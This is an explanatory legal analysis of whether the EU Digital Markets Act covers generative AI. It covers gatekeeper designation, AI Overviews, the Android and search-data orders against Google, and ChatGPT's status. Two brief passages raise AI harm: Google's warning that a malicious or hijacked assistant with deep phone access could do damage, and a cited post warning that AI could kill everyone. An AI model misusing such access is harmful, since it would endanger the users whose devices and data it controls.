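# Damien Geradin on whether the EU Digital Markets Act can reach generative AI

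## What does the Digital Markets Act regulate, and what has Damien Geradin said about it?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), European Union Regulation 2022/1925, puts fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. It entered into force in November 2022, and the first companies have had to comply since March 2024. The European Commission enforces it.

The DMA lets the European Commission skip steps that ordinary competition law requires. Article 102 of the EU Treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position, and to use it the Commission must define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove that particular conduct was abusive. In the Google Shopping case this took from 2010 to 2017. Under the DMA, the Commission instead designates a company as a "gatekeeper", which must then follow a set of rules, such as a ban on ranking its own services above rivals' similar services. Reporting on its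 DMA work in 2025, the Commission gives the law two aims: fair treatment of those who use the platforms, and "contestability", meaning that other companies have a real chance to compete.

The final text of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) predates ChatGPT by a few months, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to generative AI. Damien Geradin, a Brussels competition lawyer and professor, has written about the DMA since it was a proposal.

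### The ten core platform services

The Commission can designate a company only for a "core platform service". Article 2(2) of the DMA lists ten kinds, and a digital service that fits none of them falls outside the law, however many people use it. The table shows the ten kinds, with the products the Commission named in its first round of designations in September 2023.

| Core platform service | In plain words | Named in September 2023 |
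|---|---|---|
| Online intermediation services | Marketplaces, app stores and similar services where businesses meet customers | Amazon Marketplace, App Store, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, Meta Marketplace |
| Online search engines | Web search | Google Search |
| Online social networking services | Social networks | Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok |
| Video-sharing platform services | Sites for user-uploaded video | YouTube |
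| Number-independent interpersonal communications services | Messaging and calls over the internet, outside the telephone network | WhatsApp, Messenger |
| Operating systems | Software that runs a phone or computer | Android, iOS, Windows |
| Web browsers | Software for opening web pages | Chrome, Safari |
| Virtual assistants | Software that handles requests and gives access to other services or devices | None |
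| Cloud computing services | Rented computing power and storage | None |
| Online advertising services | Systems for selling and placing ads | Those of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |

The Commission's December 2020 proposal had eight of these. Negotiations with the European Parliament and the member states added web browsers and virtual assistants. Virtual assistants at that time were products like Siri and Alexa, which set timers, played music and answered short questions.

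### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* sets out three criteria a company must meet to be designated a gatekeeper. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users. Business users are those who use a platform to supply goods or services, such as app developers or hotels, and end users are all other users. Finally, the company's position must be entrenched and durable. The law is slightly wider than the summary on this third criterion, because it also covers a company that will foreseeably hold such a position in the near future.

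These criteria are vague, so Article 3(2) attaches a number to each. A company that reaches all of the numbers is presumptively a gatekeeper.

- **Impact on the internal market:** annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states.
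- **Important gateway:** at least 45 million monthly active end users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 yearly active business users established there.
- **Entrenched position:** both of those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

The first threshold applies to the whole company and the other two apply to a single service, so a very rich company can run a service that is too small to count. The three-year condition also means that a service that opened at the end of 2022 could not meet all three thresholds until the end of 2025, even if it had become enormous within months.

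A company that crosses the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the underlying criteria despite its numbers, and in 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. The Commission can also designate a company whose service falls below the thresholds but meets the criteria, after a formal inquiry called a market investigation. It did this in April 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had far more business users than the threshold requires but too few end users.

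The Commission can, on its own authority, designate a company with fewer than 45 million users or decline to designate one that meets the numerical thresholds. It would need new legislation to add another kind of service to the list of ten.

The first gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft, designated for a total of 22 services. Booking became the seventh in May 2024, and Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act* listed the same seven in September 2025. Each designation covers particular services, so Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn but has no DMA duties for its search engine Bing, which the Commission examined and decided not to designate. Companies have challenged these decisions in court. Apple contested the application of the DMA to iOS and the App Store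 and lost in July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026).

### Why generative AI raises a question

Generative AI is not among the ten core platform services the DMA lists. The DMA entered into force the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* points out, and legislators had settled the text earlier that year. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act on the Rocks* assumes that the law was not initially meant for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

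The legislators' intentions do not settle whether the DMA covers generative AI, though, because its ten categories broadly describe what a service does, and a product invented later can still fit one. In December 2025, the High-Level Group, a body of regulators that advises the European Commission on the DMA, wrote in its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* that the extent to which the law covers AI services still needs clarifying. The Commission included a separate questionnaire on AI for interested parties in its 2026 review of the law.

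People use "AI" to mean several different things in this debate, and the legal answer can depend on which one they mean. Generative AI is the widest term. Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, a policy brief for the Commission, define it as neural networks that can generate high-quality text, images and other content based on their training data. A foundation model is a large general model on which developers can build many different products. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* uses the common description of such models as "trained on broad data". Most people use these products rather than the foundation model directly.

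The best-known of those products is the chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and the GPT models that power it are foundation models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a chatbot mainly gives conversational answers or completes limited tasks, a virtual assistant connects the user to other services or devices, and an AI agent keeps acting after the first request, across several tools and data sources. The firm wants lawyers to classify a service by what it does in practice. That seems right, but it means the classification can change as a service gains features. A chatbot that becomes able to book a table or order groceries has moved towards being a virtual assistant, even if its name stays the same. Virtual assistant is the only one of the three terms on the DMA's list.

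The other distinction concerns how a company offers the AI. Embedded AI is generative AI inside a service that the Commission has already designated, such as the AI-written answers at the top of Google Search. A stand-alone AI service is a product in its own right, such as ChatGPT. The paper *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* favours adding generative AI to the list, but accepts that the DMA may already catch some of it indirectly when gatekeepers build it into their core platform services. According to a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the DMA cannot reach a new AI company, whatever its size or growth, if its stand-alone product fits none of the ten categories.

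Google builds its Gemini models into search and also offers Gemini as a separate app, which is not a designated service even though Google is a gatekeeper. *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* suggests that some of the gatekeeper duties might also apply to a product like this.

### Damien Geradin and his view of gatekeepers

Geradin is the founding partner of Geradin Partners, a competition law firm. According to his PYMNTS biography, he was previously a partner at Euclid Law and, before that, in the Brussels office of Covington & Burling, and has worked for clients in many Commission investigations, mostly in technology, media and telecommunications. An older profile, ICLE's *Damien Geradin*, says he runs a Brussels boutique called EDGE Legal Thinking. He has also long been a professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. His biography at Informa Connect, a conference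 organiser, lists 21 books, more than 150 law review articles and his role as founding editor of the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*.

Geradin has a professional stake in how courts and regulators read the DMA. The Informa Connect biography describes a "Platform Law" practice that advises both companies that operate platforms and companies that depend on them. Some clients would gain from a wide definition of gatekeeper and others from a narrow one. The biography does not name the clients or indicate which group matters more to the firm.

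Geradin's 2021 and 2022 posts on The Platform Law Blog, which his firm publishes, show more clearly that he wanted the big platforms regulated soon. He accused Apple of a "constructive refusal to comply with the law" after the Dutch competition authority ruled against its payment terms for dating apps, and in another post he asked whether the company was a threat to the rule of law. He called the British competition authority's interim report on mobile ecosystems "a great piece of work".

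Four of his texts from those years deal with the DMA itself:

- *What Is a Digital Gatekeeper?* (2021), a paper on which platforms the Commission's proposal ought to capture.
- *Digital Markets Act (DMA): Where is the Council Headed to?* (autumn 2021), a post on the negotiations, in which he called the law's objectives of contestability and fairness "more desirable than ever".
- The Platform Law Blog's *The DMA should stay true to its principles, or it could fail* (2021), his post of 8 November on the idea behind the proposal.
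- *One needed area of improvement for the Digital Markets Act: The designation of gatekeepers* (early 2022), a post written as France took over the Council presidency and hoped to finish the negotiations by the end of March.

In the November 2021 post, Geradin wrote that a small number of large platforms have become gatekeepers "in that they operate one or more important 'gateways'" between business users and end users. He called this the core idea of the proposal, and he thought the DMA was right to regulate companies in that position.

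This definition mentions size, but on this view a platform is a gatekeeper mainly because other businesses have to go through it to reach their customers. Pingen (2026) describes the same worry about platforms acting as bottlenecks in *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The second of the three criteria in the final law uses almost the same words as Geradin's post. The thresholds, by contrast, only count users, and having 45 million end users and 10,000 business users does not prove that either group lacks another way to reach the other. This is one reason why designation was worth arguing about in early 2022, and why the final law lets the Commission designate companies below the thresholds and exempt companies that meet them.

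All of this predates ChatGPT. A search for papers, blog posts, consultation responses, interviews and talks by Geradin on generative AI and the DMA found none. The search did not cover all of his posts after early 2022, and he publishes a great deal, so he may well have addressed the subject somewhere. His view can't be inferred from his general theory of gatekeepers, which raises the question of whether businesses depend on an AI service to reach customers, because people who share the theory can disagree on the answer.

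Geradin's colleagues have also written about AI, and their views are easily mistaken for his because the firm and its blog are so closely tied to him. Marc Barennes and Stefano Belle wrote *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition* for The Platform Law Blog, on the French competition authority's opinion of June 2024. Thomas Höppner and Steffen Uphues published an article in July 2024 on the antitrust implications of building generative AI into core platform services. Konstantina Bania, another frequent author on the blog, wrote a May 2026 piece on how courts review competition and DMA decisions, which is listed on PYMNTS's *TechReg Blog*. Another post, from 2026, opens with a former Anthropic developer's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the listing at LexBlog's *Geradin Partners* gives no author.

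## Does the DMA already cover AI built into search and other regulated services?

The DMA covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, because its duties apply to the whole service and the AI is part of how that service works. Regulators have held this view since the *High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act Public Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The group added that compliance checks must examine how the AI determines the conduct the rules cover. If a language model ranks search results, for example, the ranking rules apply to its output. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), part of its April 2026 review of the DMA, the European Commission took the same view and made Alphabet responsible for ensuring that the AI answers in Google Search comply.

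It is harder to tell when AI is part of the designated service, because a company can put a new product on the same screen as an old one without merging the two. In its December 2025 joint paper, the High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act accepted that an AI component may belong to an existing core platform service or be a distinct service, and that either could affect how the DMA applies. The group gave no test for telling them apart. This matters most for Google's AI Overviews.

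### AI Overviews and the ban on self-preferencing

Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google Search, in the EU in late March 2025. It added AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, in October. Trade associations told the European Commission that the summaries reduce clicks to the sites whose content they use, and that Google pays nothing for that content.

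Geradin's colleague Thomas Höppner criticised the launch of AI Overviews the week it happened. In a LinkedIn post titled *Breaking Things*, he called the feature a "traffic-killer" and its launch legally "bold", since the Commission had issued preliminary findings on self-preferencing in Google Search only a week before. He pointed out that those findings dealt with rich content, such as sports and financial results, shown directly on the results page. An AI summary does something similar for almost any subject.

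The rule at issue is Article 6(5), the ban on gatekeepers ranking their own services above rivals' similar ones. It also requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. The Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking it in July 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports; the rest of the total was for Google Play. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the three things the Commission had to show:

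- Google offers a service that is distinct from Google Search or additional to it, and that appears in or beside the search results.
- Other companies offer similar services that Google Search also ranks.
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

The Commission found this for nine services, including shopping, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games. AI Overviews were not among the nine, but the reasoning can be applied to AI.

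EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission treated a block on the results page as a separate service when it did something other than this kind of search. In some cases the decisive factor was the block's function, such as filtering and comparing hotel offers, and in others it was the source of the content. Google filled its sports block mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers and wrote its own games, so neither came from searching the web.

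The best argument for calling AI Overviews a separate service is that Google writes them. An ordinary result links to someone else's page, while an overview is a new text that readers can use without visiting any page. The DMA's recitals also mention specialised groups of results that some users regard as a distinct service, and Google gives AI Mode its own name and tab. Similar services from other companies are easy to find. The Commission compared Google's sports block with sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe, which Google ranks as ordinary links. A health site could likewise compare itself with an overview that answers a medical question.

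The argument on the other side is that Google draws on its index of the open web to write an overview and links to pages it has used, which is much closer to searching all websites than licensing football scores is. "In any format" is also broad enough to include a paragraph of prose. And the Commission decided in the same month that chatbots with search functions qualify as search engines when their providers ask for Google's search data. If a chatbot that searches the web and writes up what it finds counts as a search engine, it is awkward to say that Google's overview, which does much the same, is not search. The Commission could reply that only the search component of a chatbot counts.

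On these tests, a short summary with links looks more like part of Google Search than a separate service. AI Mode is harder to classify, because people can also use it to draft a letter or plan a week's meals, which has little to do with finding websites.

Publishers' protection under the DMA depends on whether Google's AI overview is a separate service or part of search. If it is separate, Google may not give it a better position or a more attractive display than similar services from publishers, and the Commission could order changes to the page. If it is part of search, Google is not favouring another service of its own, and publishers have to rely on the requirement that ranking conditions be fair. The DMA's definition of ranking covers any technology and even a single result, so Google's choice of which sites an overview cites is arguably a ranking. A publisher could then complain that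 Google left its site out unfairly, but not that the overview exists. Neither reading would oblige Google to pay for content.

The Commission has not chosen between them. When it announced the fine, it noted that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that talks would continue. Google's proposals are weak evidence that the principles cover AI, since a company facing periodic penalties may offer more than the law requires. In September 2026 Google introduced its changes to European search results and warned that they lower quality. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, notes that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

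Publishers can also go to a national court. Liligo, a French travel search company, sued Alphabet in Paris in October 2025 over self-preferencing in search. National courts may not contradict a Commission decision under the DMA, but the Commission has not made one on AI Overviews.

### Fair access to search

Article 6(12) may suit publishers better because it applies whether or not the AI answer is a separate service. It requires gatekeepers to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to app stores, search engines and social networks.

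Publishers complain that they cannot keep their content out of AI answers without losing their place in Google Search. If they are right, supplying text for the AI is in effect a condition of access to Search. Under the DMA's recitals, a condition is unfair if it gives the gatekeeper an advantage out of proportion to the service it provides, or puts business users at a disadvantage in offering a service similar to the gatekeeper's. A news site that loses readers to an AI summary of its own text could argue that both apply.

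The gatekeepers told the European Commission that payment and licensing fall outside Article 6(12). Some respondents to its consultation asked for an amendment to cover content licensing, which suggests they doubt the current text covers it. The Commission has declined to issue guidance until it has more experience. Its first investigation under this article, opened in November 2025, concerns Google's demotion of parts of news publishers' websites, not AI. The Commission is examining Google's use of publishers' content for AI under ordinary competition law.

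### Personal data and tied products

Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or uses that data in a service it provides separately. The other service does not have to be designated. Google therefore needs consent before it uses someone's search history in the Gemini app. But if AI Mode is part of Google Search, using search data there involves no transfer to a separate service. Google therefore has reason to want its AI features classified as search, because it then avoids the ban on favouring them and may avoid needing consent.

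According to the European Commission, more than 45% of users withhold consent at some gatekeepers, and as many as 90% refuse some consent requests. The Commission intends to keep assessing how the consent rule applies to new separate services, including AI. Another duty bars gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with those businesses, which limits what gatekeepers can train their models on.

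Article 5(8) restricts tying, where a company makes one product a condition of getting another. A gatekeeper may not require people to register for another core platform service in order to use a designated one. After talks with the Commission, Google stopped requiring users of Android, YouTube and Google Play to sign up for Gmail. The rule applied to Gmail, even though it isn't designated, because email falls within one of the DMA's ten categories of core platform service and Gmail has enough users.

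Article 5(8) may not cover a stand-alone chatbot. Tech Policy Press cites Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her coauthors, who point out that the rule applies only between core platform services. Google could therefore require Android users to have a Gemini account, unless Gemini fits one of the ten categories of core platform service. The rule also covers only compulsory registration or subscription, so it would not stop Google from installing Gemini on every phone if people didn't have to use it. Courts are unlikely to interpret the rule more broadly, because the legislators considered a general ban on tying and decided against it.

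### Rival assistants on Android

The DMA can also help AI companies without regulating any AI service. In its joint paper, the High-Level Group identified two areas where the DMA could do so: access to infrastructure and distribution, and access to data. Höppner wrote on LinkedIn that the group "rightly identifies" them, according to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers' AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two "specification proceedings" against Google, one on distribution through Android and the other on search data. In such proceedings, the Commission spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. The result is binding, but the Commission does not find a breach or impose a fine.

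The Android case rests on Article 6(7), which requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and many of the features that make an assistant useful have been almost exclusive to Gemini. In April, the European Commission presented draft measures that would let competing assistants carry out tasks in a user's apps, such as sending an email or ordering food (*Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026).

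The final decision of 16 July covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services sorts into four groups:

- **Starting the assistant:** a user can call up a rival by voice, as with "Hey Google", or by holding down the home button.
- **Understanding the context:** with consent, a rival can use what is on the screen, data from the microphone and camera, and information that apps have agreed to share.
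- **Acting for the user:** a rival can change phone settings or work through several steps in another app, for example to order the items on a shopping list.
- **Using the phone's resources:** a rival can run in the background and use AI models stored on the device, on the same terms as Google's services.

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, and may not reserve it for the user's default assistant. It has until 1 August 2027 to comply, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

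The Commission treats the Gemini Nano models already installed on Android phones as part of the designated operating system, so rivals are entitled to equal access to them. The decision also requires that rivals get the same access to Android as the Gemini app, but it does not regulate the app itself as a service.

Google objected that the order would make phones less safe, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails in the hardware (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or hijacked. The Commission responded with a certification scheme. For five of the most sensitive features, Google may set objective privacy and security conditions, and independent third parties as well as Google will certify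 that an app meets them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* compares the April draft with the final decision and concludes that the Commission let Google keep some of the control it had planned to take away. Much will depend on how strict Google's conditions are. Google must publish a draft of them by February 2027.

### Search data for chatbots

Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click on, but only with other providers of online search engines. Google had offered a dataset before the proceedings, but hardly anyone took it up. The dataset excluded AI chatbots and left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data.

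The July decision lets chatbot providers qualify if their chatbot offers search functions, which was still undecided when the Commission opened the case. A provider must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must pass an independent audit before it receives anything.

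The permitted uses are narrow. A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its product finds current information on the web, a step known as grounding. It may not train a general-purpose AI model on the data, use it for advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. The order therefore helps chatbots compete with Google in search but has little effect on competition between the underlying models.

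Google must remove names, account details and exact times from the data, and leave out queries that contain rare terms. Each remaining user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Providers can receive the data for up to five years, at a price based mainly on Google's extra costs of sharing it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the records will be daily and will show which small statistical region a user is in.

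Google thinks this is not enough. In September 2026 it challenged both orders at the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its complaint that it must hand over "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The strength of the complaint depends on whether someone could still identify users by combining the shared records with other information. The Commission relies partly on contracts and yearly audits to prevent this, and it can reopen the decision if independent tests show that the anonymisation fails.

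An appeal does not suspend an order automatically. Unless the court grants a suspension, Google has to start sharing search data in January 2027.

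## Do chatbots and foundation models fit a category already in the DMA?

According to the European Commission, a chatbot that searches the web counts as an online search engine. A chatbot that operates other services for its users may count as a virtual assistant. Foundation models fit the DMA's categories much less easily. To be designated, a company must also meet the conditions for a gatekeeper, and OpenAI does not yet meet all of them for ChatGPT.

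### Online search engine

The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses. Under that definition, a search engine is a service that searches "in principle, all websites" for a query on any subject and in any form, and returns results "in any format".

Search results in "any format" can include prose, as with AI Overviews, but a chatbot does not always search the web. ChatGPT can explain photosynthesis from its training, but it has to look up yesterday's football scores.

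During the proceedings on search data, Alphabet argued that chatbots are not search engines. Rijo reports that the company classified them as virtual assistants because people use them for other purposes and because, it said, they cannot handle "navigational" queries, in which someone types a site's name to reach it. The Commission answered that "any subject" in the definition of a search engine refers to the topic of a query, not the user's purpose, and that chatbots do give links to sites when users ask for them.

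The Commission described a chatbot with search as two systems: a language model that writes the text, and a search component that crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks web pages, much as Google does. On this view, a company provides a search engine even if that component is part of a larger product.

That is persuasive for the search component. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* criticised the July decision for not explaining why chatbots are comparable to ordinary search engines, but it appeared before the Commission released its full reasoning. The reasoning does not extend to the rest of the chatbot. PPC Land reports that the Commission placed games that Google codes itself outside search, and an answer that ChatGPT writes purely from its model resembles those games. OpenAI trained the model partly on web pages, but the user's question does not trigger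 a search of them.

The July decision concerns who may receive Google's data and does not designate any company as a gatekeeper. But the DMA uses the same definition of a search engine for data access and for designation, so a chatbot company that asks for the data as a search engine will struggle to deny that it is one if the Commission later wants to designate it. The Commission's pricing rules allow for that possibility by letting Google charge an extra margin, in exceptional circumstances, to a recipient whose search engine is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds.

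### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and systemic risks. The decision was based on an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, compared with the DSA threshold of 45 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, dates this figure to the six months up to March 2026. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, pay for yearly independent audits and give researchers access to some of its data.

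Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only a fraction of ChatGPT's EU users use search. They compare the decision to the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. It remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

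The DSA and the DMA define a search engine in almost the same words. The main difference is that the DSA requires an "intermediary service", while the DMA requires only a "digital service". In EU law, an intermediary transmits or stores information that other people provide, a description that fits poorly with a program that composes its own text. Hogan Lovells reported in June 2026 that two Italian authorities disagreed about whether AI agents are intermediaries. That dispute doesn't affect the DMA's definition, so a service that qualifies as a search engine under the DSA should also qualify under the DMA.

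The DSA designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA, because it depends only on the number of users. That suits a law about systemic risk, since a service with 45 million users can do harm in its first month. The DMA deals with companies that other businesses cannot easily avoid, so its test also covers the company's size, its business users and how long it has held its position. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched", but they call it a heavier test than the DSA's.

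### Virtual assistant

Article 2(12) of the DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", whether the user types, speaks or gestures, and that uses this input to provide "access to other services" or control connected physical devices. Every chatbot processes such input, so whether it qualifies depends on whether it also provides access to other services or controls devices.

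Giving "access" to another service more plausibly means letting the user do something with it through the assistant, as when someone asks Alexa to play a song on Spotify, than just showing a link. If a chatbot gave access whenever it showed a link, every search engine and web browser would also be a virtual assistant, and the legislators would have had no reason to list the three separately.

ChatGPT moved in that direction in October 2025, when OpenAI began to let outside companies offer apps inside the chatbot, at first only outside the EU. A user can, for example, ask for a playlist and have Spotify make it without leaving the conversation. A version of ChatGPT with such apps fits the definition well, whereas an equally capable chatbot that only writes text does not.

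The category would affect OpenAI's duties. The provider of a designated search engine must share search data with rivals and give websites fair conditions of access. Neither duty applies to virtual assistants. The provider of a designated virtual assistant must give outside services free and effective access to the features that its own services use. Rules on self-preferencing apply to both categories. Alphabet's argument that chatbots are virtual assistants would have kept chatbots from getting Google's search data, but it also makes it harder for Alphabet to deny that the Gemini app is a virtual assistant.

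In its April report on how the DMA is working, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission committed to assessing further whether it needs to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. The Commission's question-and-answer document, *DMA Review*, repeats the commitment for AI services that are distinct from a designated service and rules out changing the criteria for designation.

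*AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reports that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their AI assistants by June. The article mentions the assistants of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As far as public reports show, no designation had followed by early December 2026.

### Does ChatGPT meet the thresholds?

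The DMA's Annex treats services in different categories as distinct, even when a company offers them as one product. ChatGPT's search function and its assistant function would therefore each need enough users of their own. The table applies the numerical conditions to both.

| Condition | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company worth at least €75 billion | Met | Met |
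| Same service in three member states | Met | Met, if it is a virtual assistant |
| 45 million monthly end users in the EU | Met for 2025 | Very probably met for 2025 |
| 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Probably met | Unknown |
| Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years | Not met, and impossible before the end of 2027 | Unlikely for 2023 to 2025, possible for 2024 to 2026 |

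**Company value.** The DMA requires a company to meet a threshold for either market value or turnover, not both. OpenAI has no stock market price, but the DMA also accepts an equivalent fair market value. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October. Its turnover would have been too low, at less than $4 billion worldwide in 2024, because the DMA threshold is €7.5 billion in the EU alone in each of three years.

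**End users.** For a search engine, the Annex counts everyone who uses it at least once in a month, for instance by entering a query. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT search under the DSA show how fast it grew:

- 11.2 million monthly users in the six months to October 2024
- 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025
- 120.4 million in its next report, which Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites
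- 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026

The DSA and the DMA count users slightly differently, but by 2025 the total was so far above 45 million that the difference did not matter.

Under the Annex, anyone who engages with a virtual assistant in any way counts as a user. That could include everyone who uses ChatGPT, a larger group than those who use its search. OpenAI does not publish a figure for how many people use ChatGPT overall in the EU.

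**Business users.** The two categories differ on who counts as a business user. A search engine's business users are the companies whose websites are in its index, even if they don't know about it. A search engine for the whole web would very likely include at least 10,000 European companies. OpenAI might object that some of its results come from another company's index, as is common among Google's challengers, but that would help only if its own index were very small.

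A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who have built an application for it or made an existing one accessible through it. By January 2024, users had made more than three million "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT that others can use. ChatGPT may have passed the threshold of 10,000 business users long ago if GPTs count as applications and enough of their developers are European businesses, but it may well fall short if only full apps such as Spotify's count. The European Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from its list in April 2025 for missing this threshold.

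The presumption that OpenAI is a gatekeeper requires 45 million monthly EU users in each of the last three complete financial years, which in December 2026 are 2023, 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT search was far below that number in 2024, so its first qualifying year is 2025 and the presumption could not apply until early 2028. If ChatGPT is treated as a virtual assistant, the presumption could apply a year sooner, in early 2027. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023, so it is unlikely to have had 45 million a month in the EU that year. It may have reached that number in 2024, and from January 2027 the three years that count will be 2024, 2025 and 2026.

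The Commission can open a market investigation without waiting, but it would then have to show that ChatGPT is an important gateway, and the numbers above provide little evidence of that. A hotel does not depend on ChatGPT merely because its website is in the index. Google has about 90% of searches, so a hotel that disappeared from ChatGPT would still have its main route to customers. OpenAI could also cite the Commission's decision not to designate Bing even though it met the thresholds.

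Geradin's gateway idea suggests the same conclusion for search, though this is an inference from his 2021 post. That conclusion would also depend on the facts at the time, since a chatbot that people use instead of Google could become a gateway quite quickly.

### Cloud computing and foundation models

A company that builds a product on a foundation model often accesses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer pays by use. The European Commission's High-Level Group uses the term "Model as a Service" for offering several foundation models this way, so that customers need not train their own.

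The DMA takes its definition of cloud computing from the EU's 2016 directive on network security, which describes a digital service that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Access to a model through an API seems to fit, because the provider assigns more computing power when demand rises and many customers share the same machines. The directive's recitals include applications and services among the resources, and companies already sell accounting software and email through the cloud, so API access could still qualify even if customers are buying answers rather than computing power.

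The thresholds are a bigger obstacle than the definition. The Annex counts as a cloud provider's business users only those that themselves provide cloud services hosted on its infrastructure. A shop that uses a GPT model to answer customers' emails does not obviously provide such a service. Even the largest cloud providers have not been designated automatically. In November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to determine whether they are important gateways despite not meeting the thresholds.

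A foundation model itself is harder to fit into a DMA category than access to it. A trained model is a large file of numbers. Developers can download an open-weight model, such as one of the Kimi models from China, and run it on their own machines, after which the maker provides no service. "Operating system" is perhaps the next closest category, because developers build applications on a model much as they build them on Windows. But the DMA defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of hardware or software, and a language model does not manage a computer's memory or start its programs.

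It is also unclear whose users to count. The DMA is designed for services with both business users and end users. A model maker's customers are developers, and the people who use a developer's app are the developer's customers. Those people may not know which model the app uses, and the developer may switch models without telling them.

*AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) warned that the law might miss generative AI systems that become gateways for other AI services. A system could become a gateway if developers had only one or two good models to choose from. On Geradin's definition, though, an indispensable supplier is not necessarily a gatekeeper.

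A supplier provides an input, whereas a gateway stands between a business and its customers. A developer with its own app still reaches its customers directly. This is also an inference from Geradin's post.

### AI agents that buy for the user

An AI agent can make a purchase for a user. Someone asks for running shoes under €100, and the agent compares shops, picks a pair and pays. The shop receives an order without having dealt with the agent's maker.

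The DMA covers marketplaces as online intermediation services, a category that requires a contract between the platform and the businesses that sell through it. An agent like this resembles a marketplace, but it has no such contract if it visits a shop's website as a human customer would.

"Virtual assistant" fits better, since the agent handles a request and uses other services to fulfil it. But the Annex counts as business users only developers who have made something available through the assistant, which excludes a shop that the agent simply visits. An agent could therefore direct a great deal of spending and still have fewer than 10,000 business users under the Annex. As agents get better at using ordinary websites, shops have less reason to build anything for them, so the count may fall.

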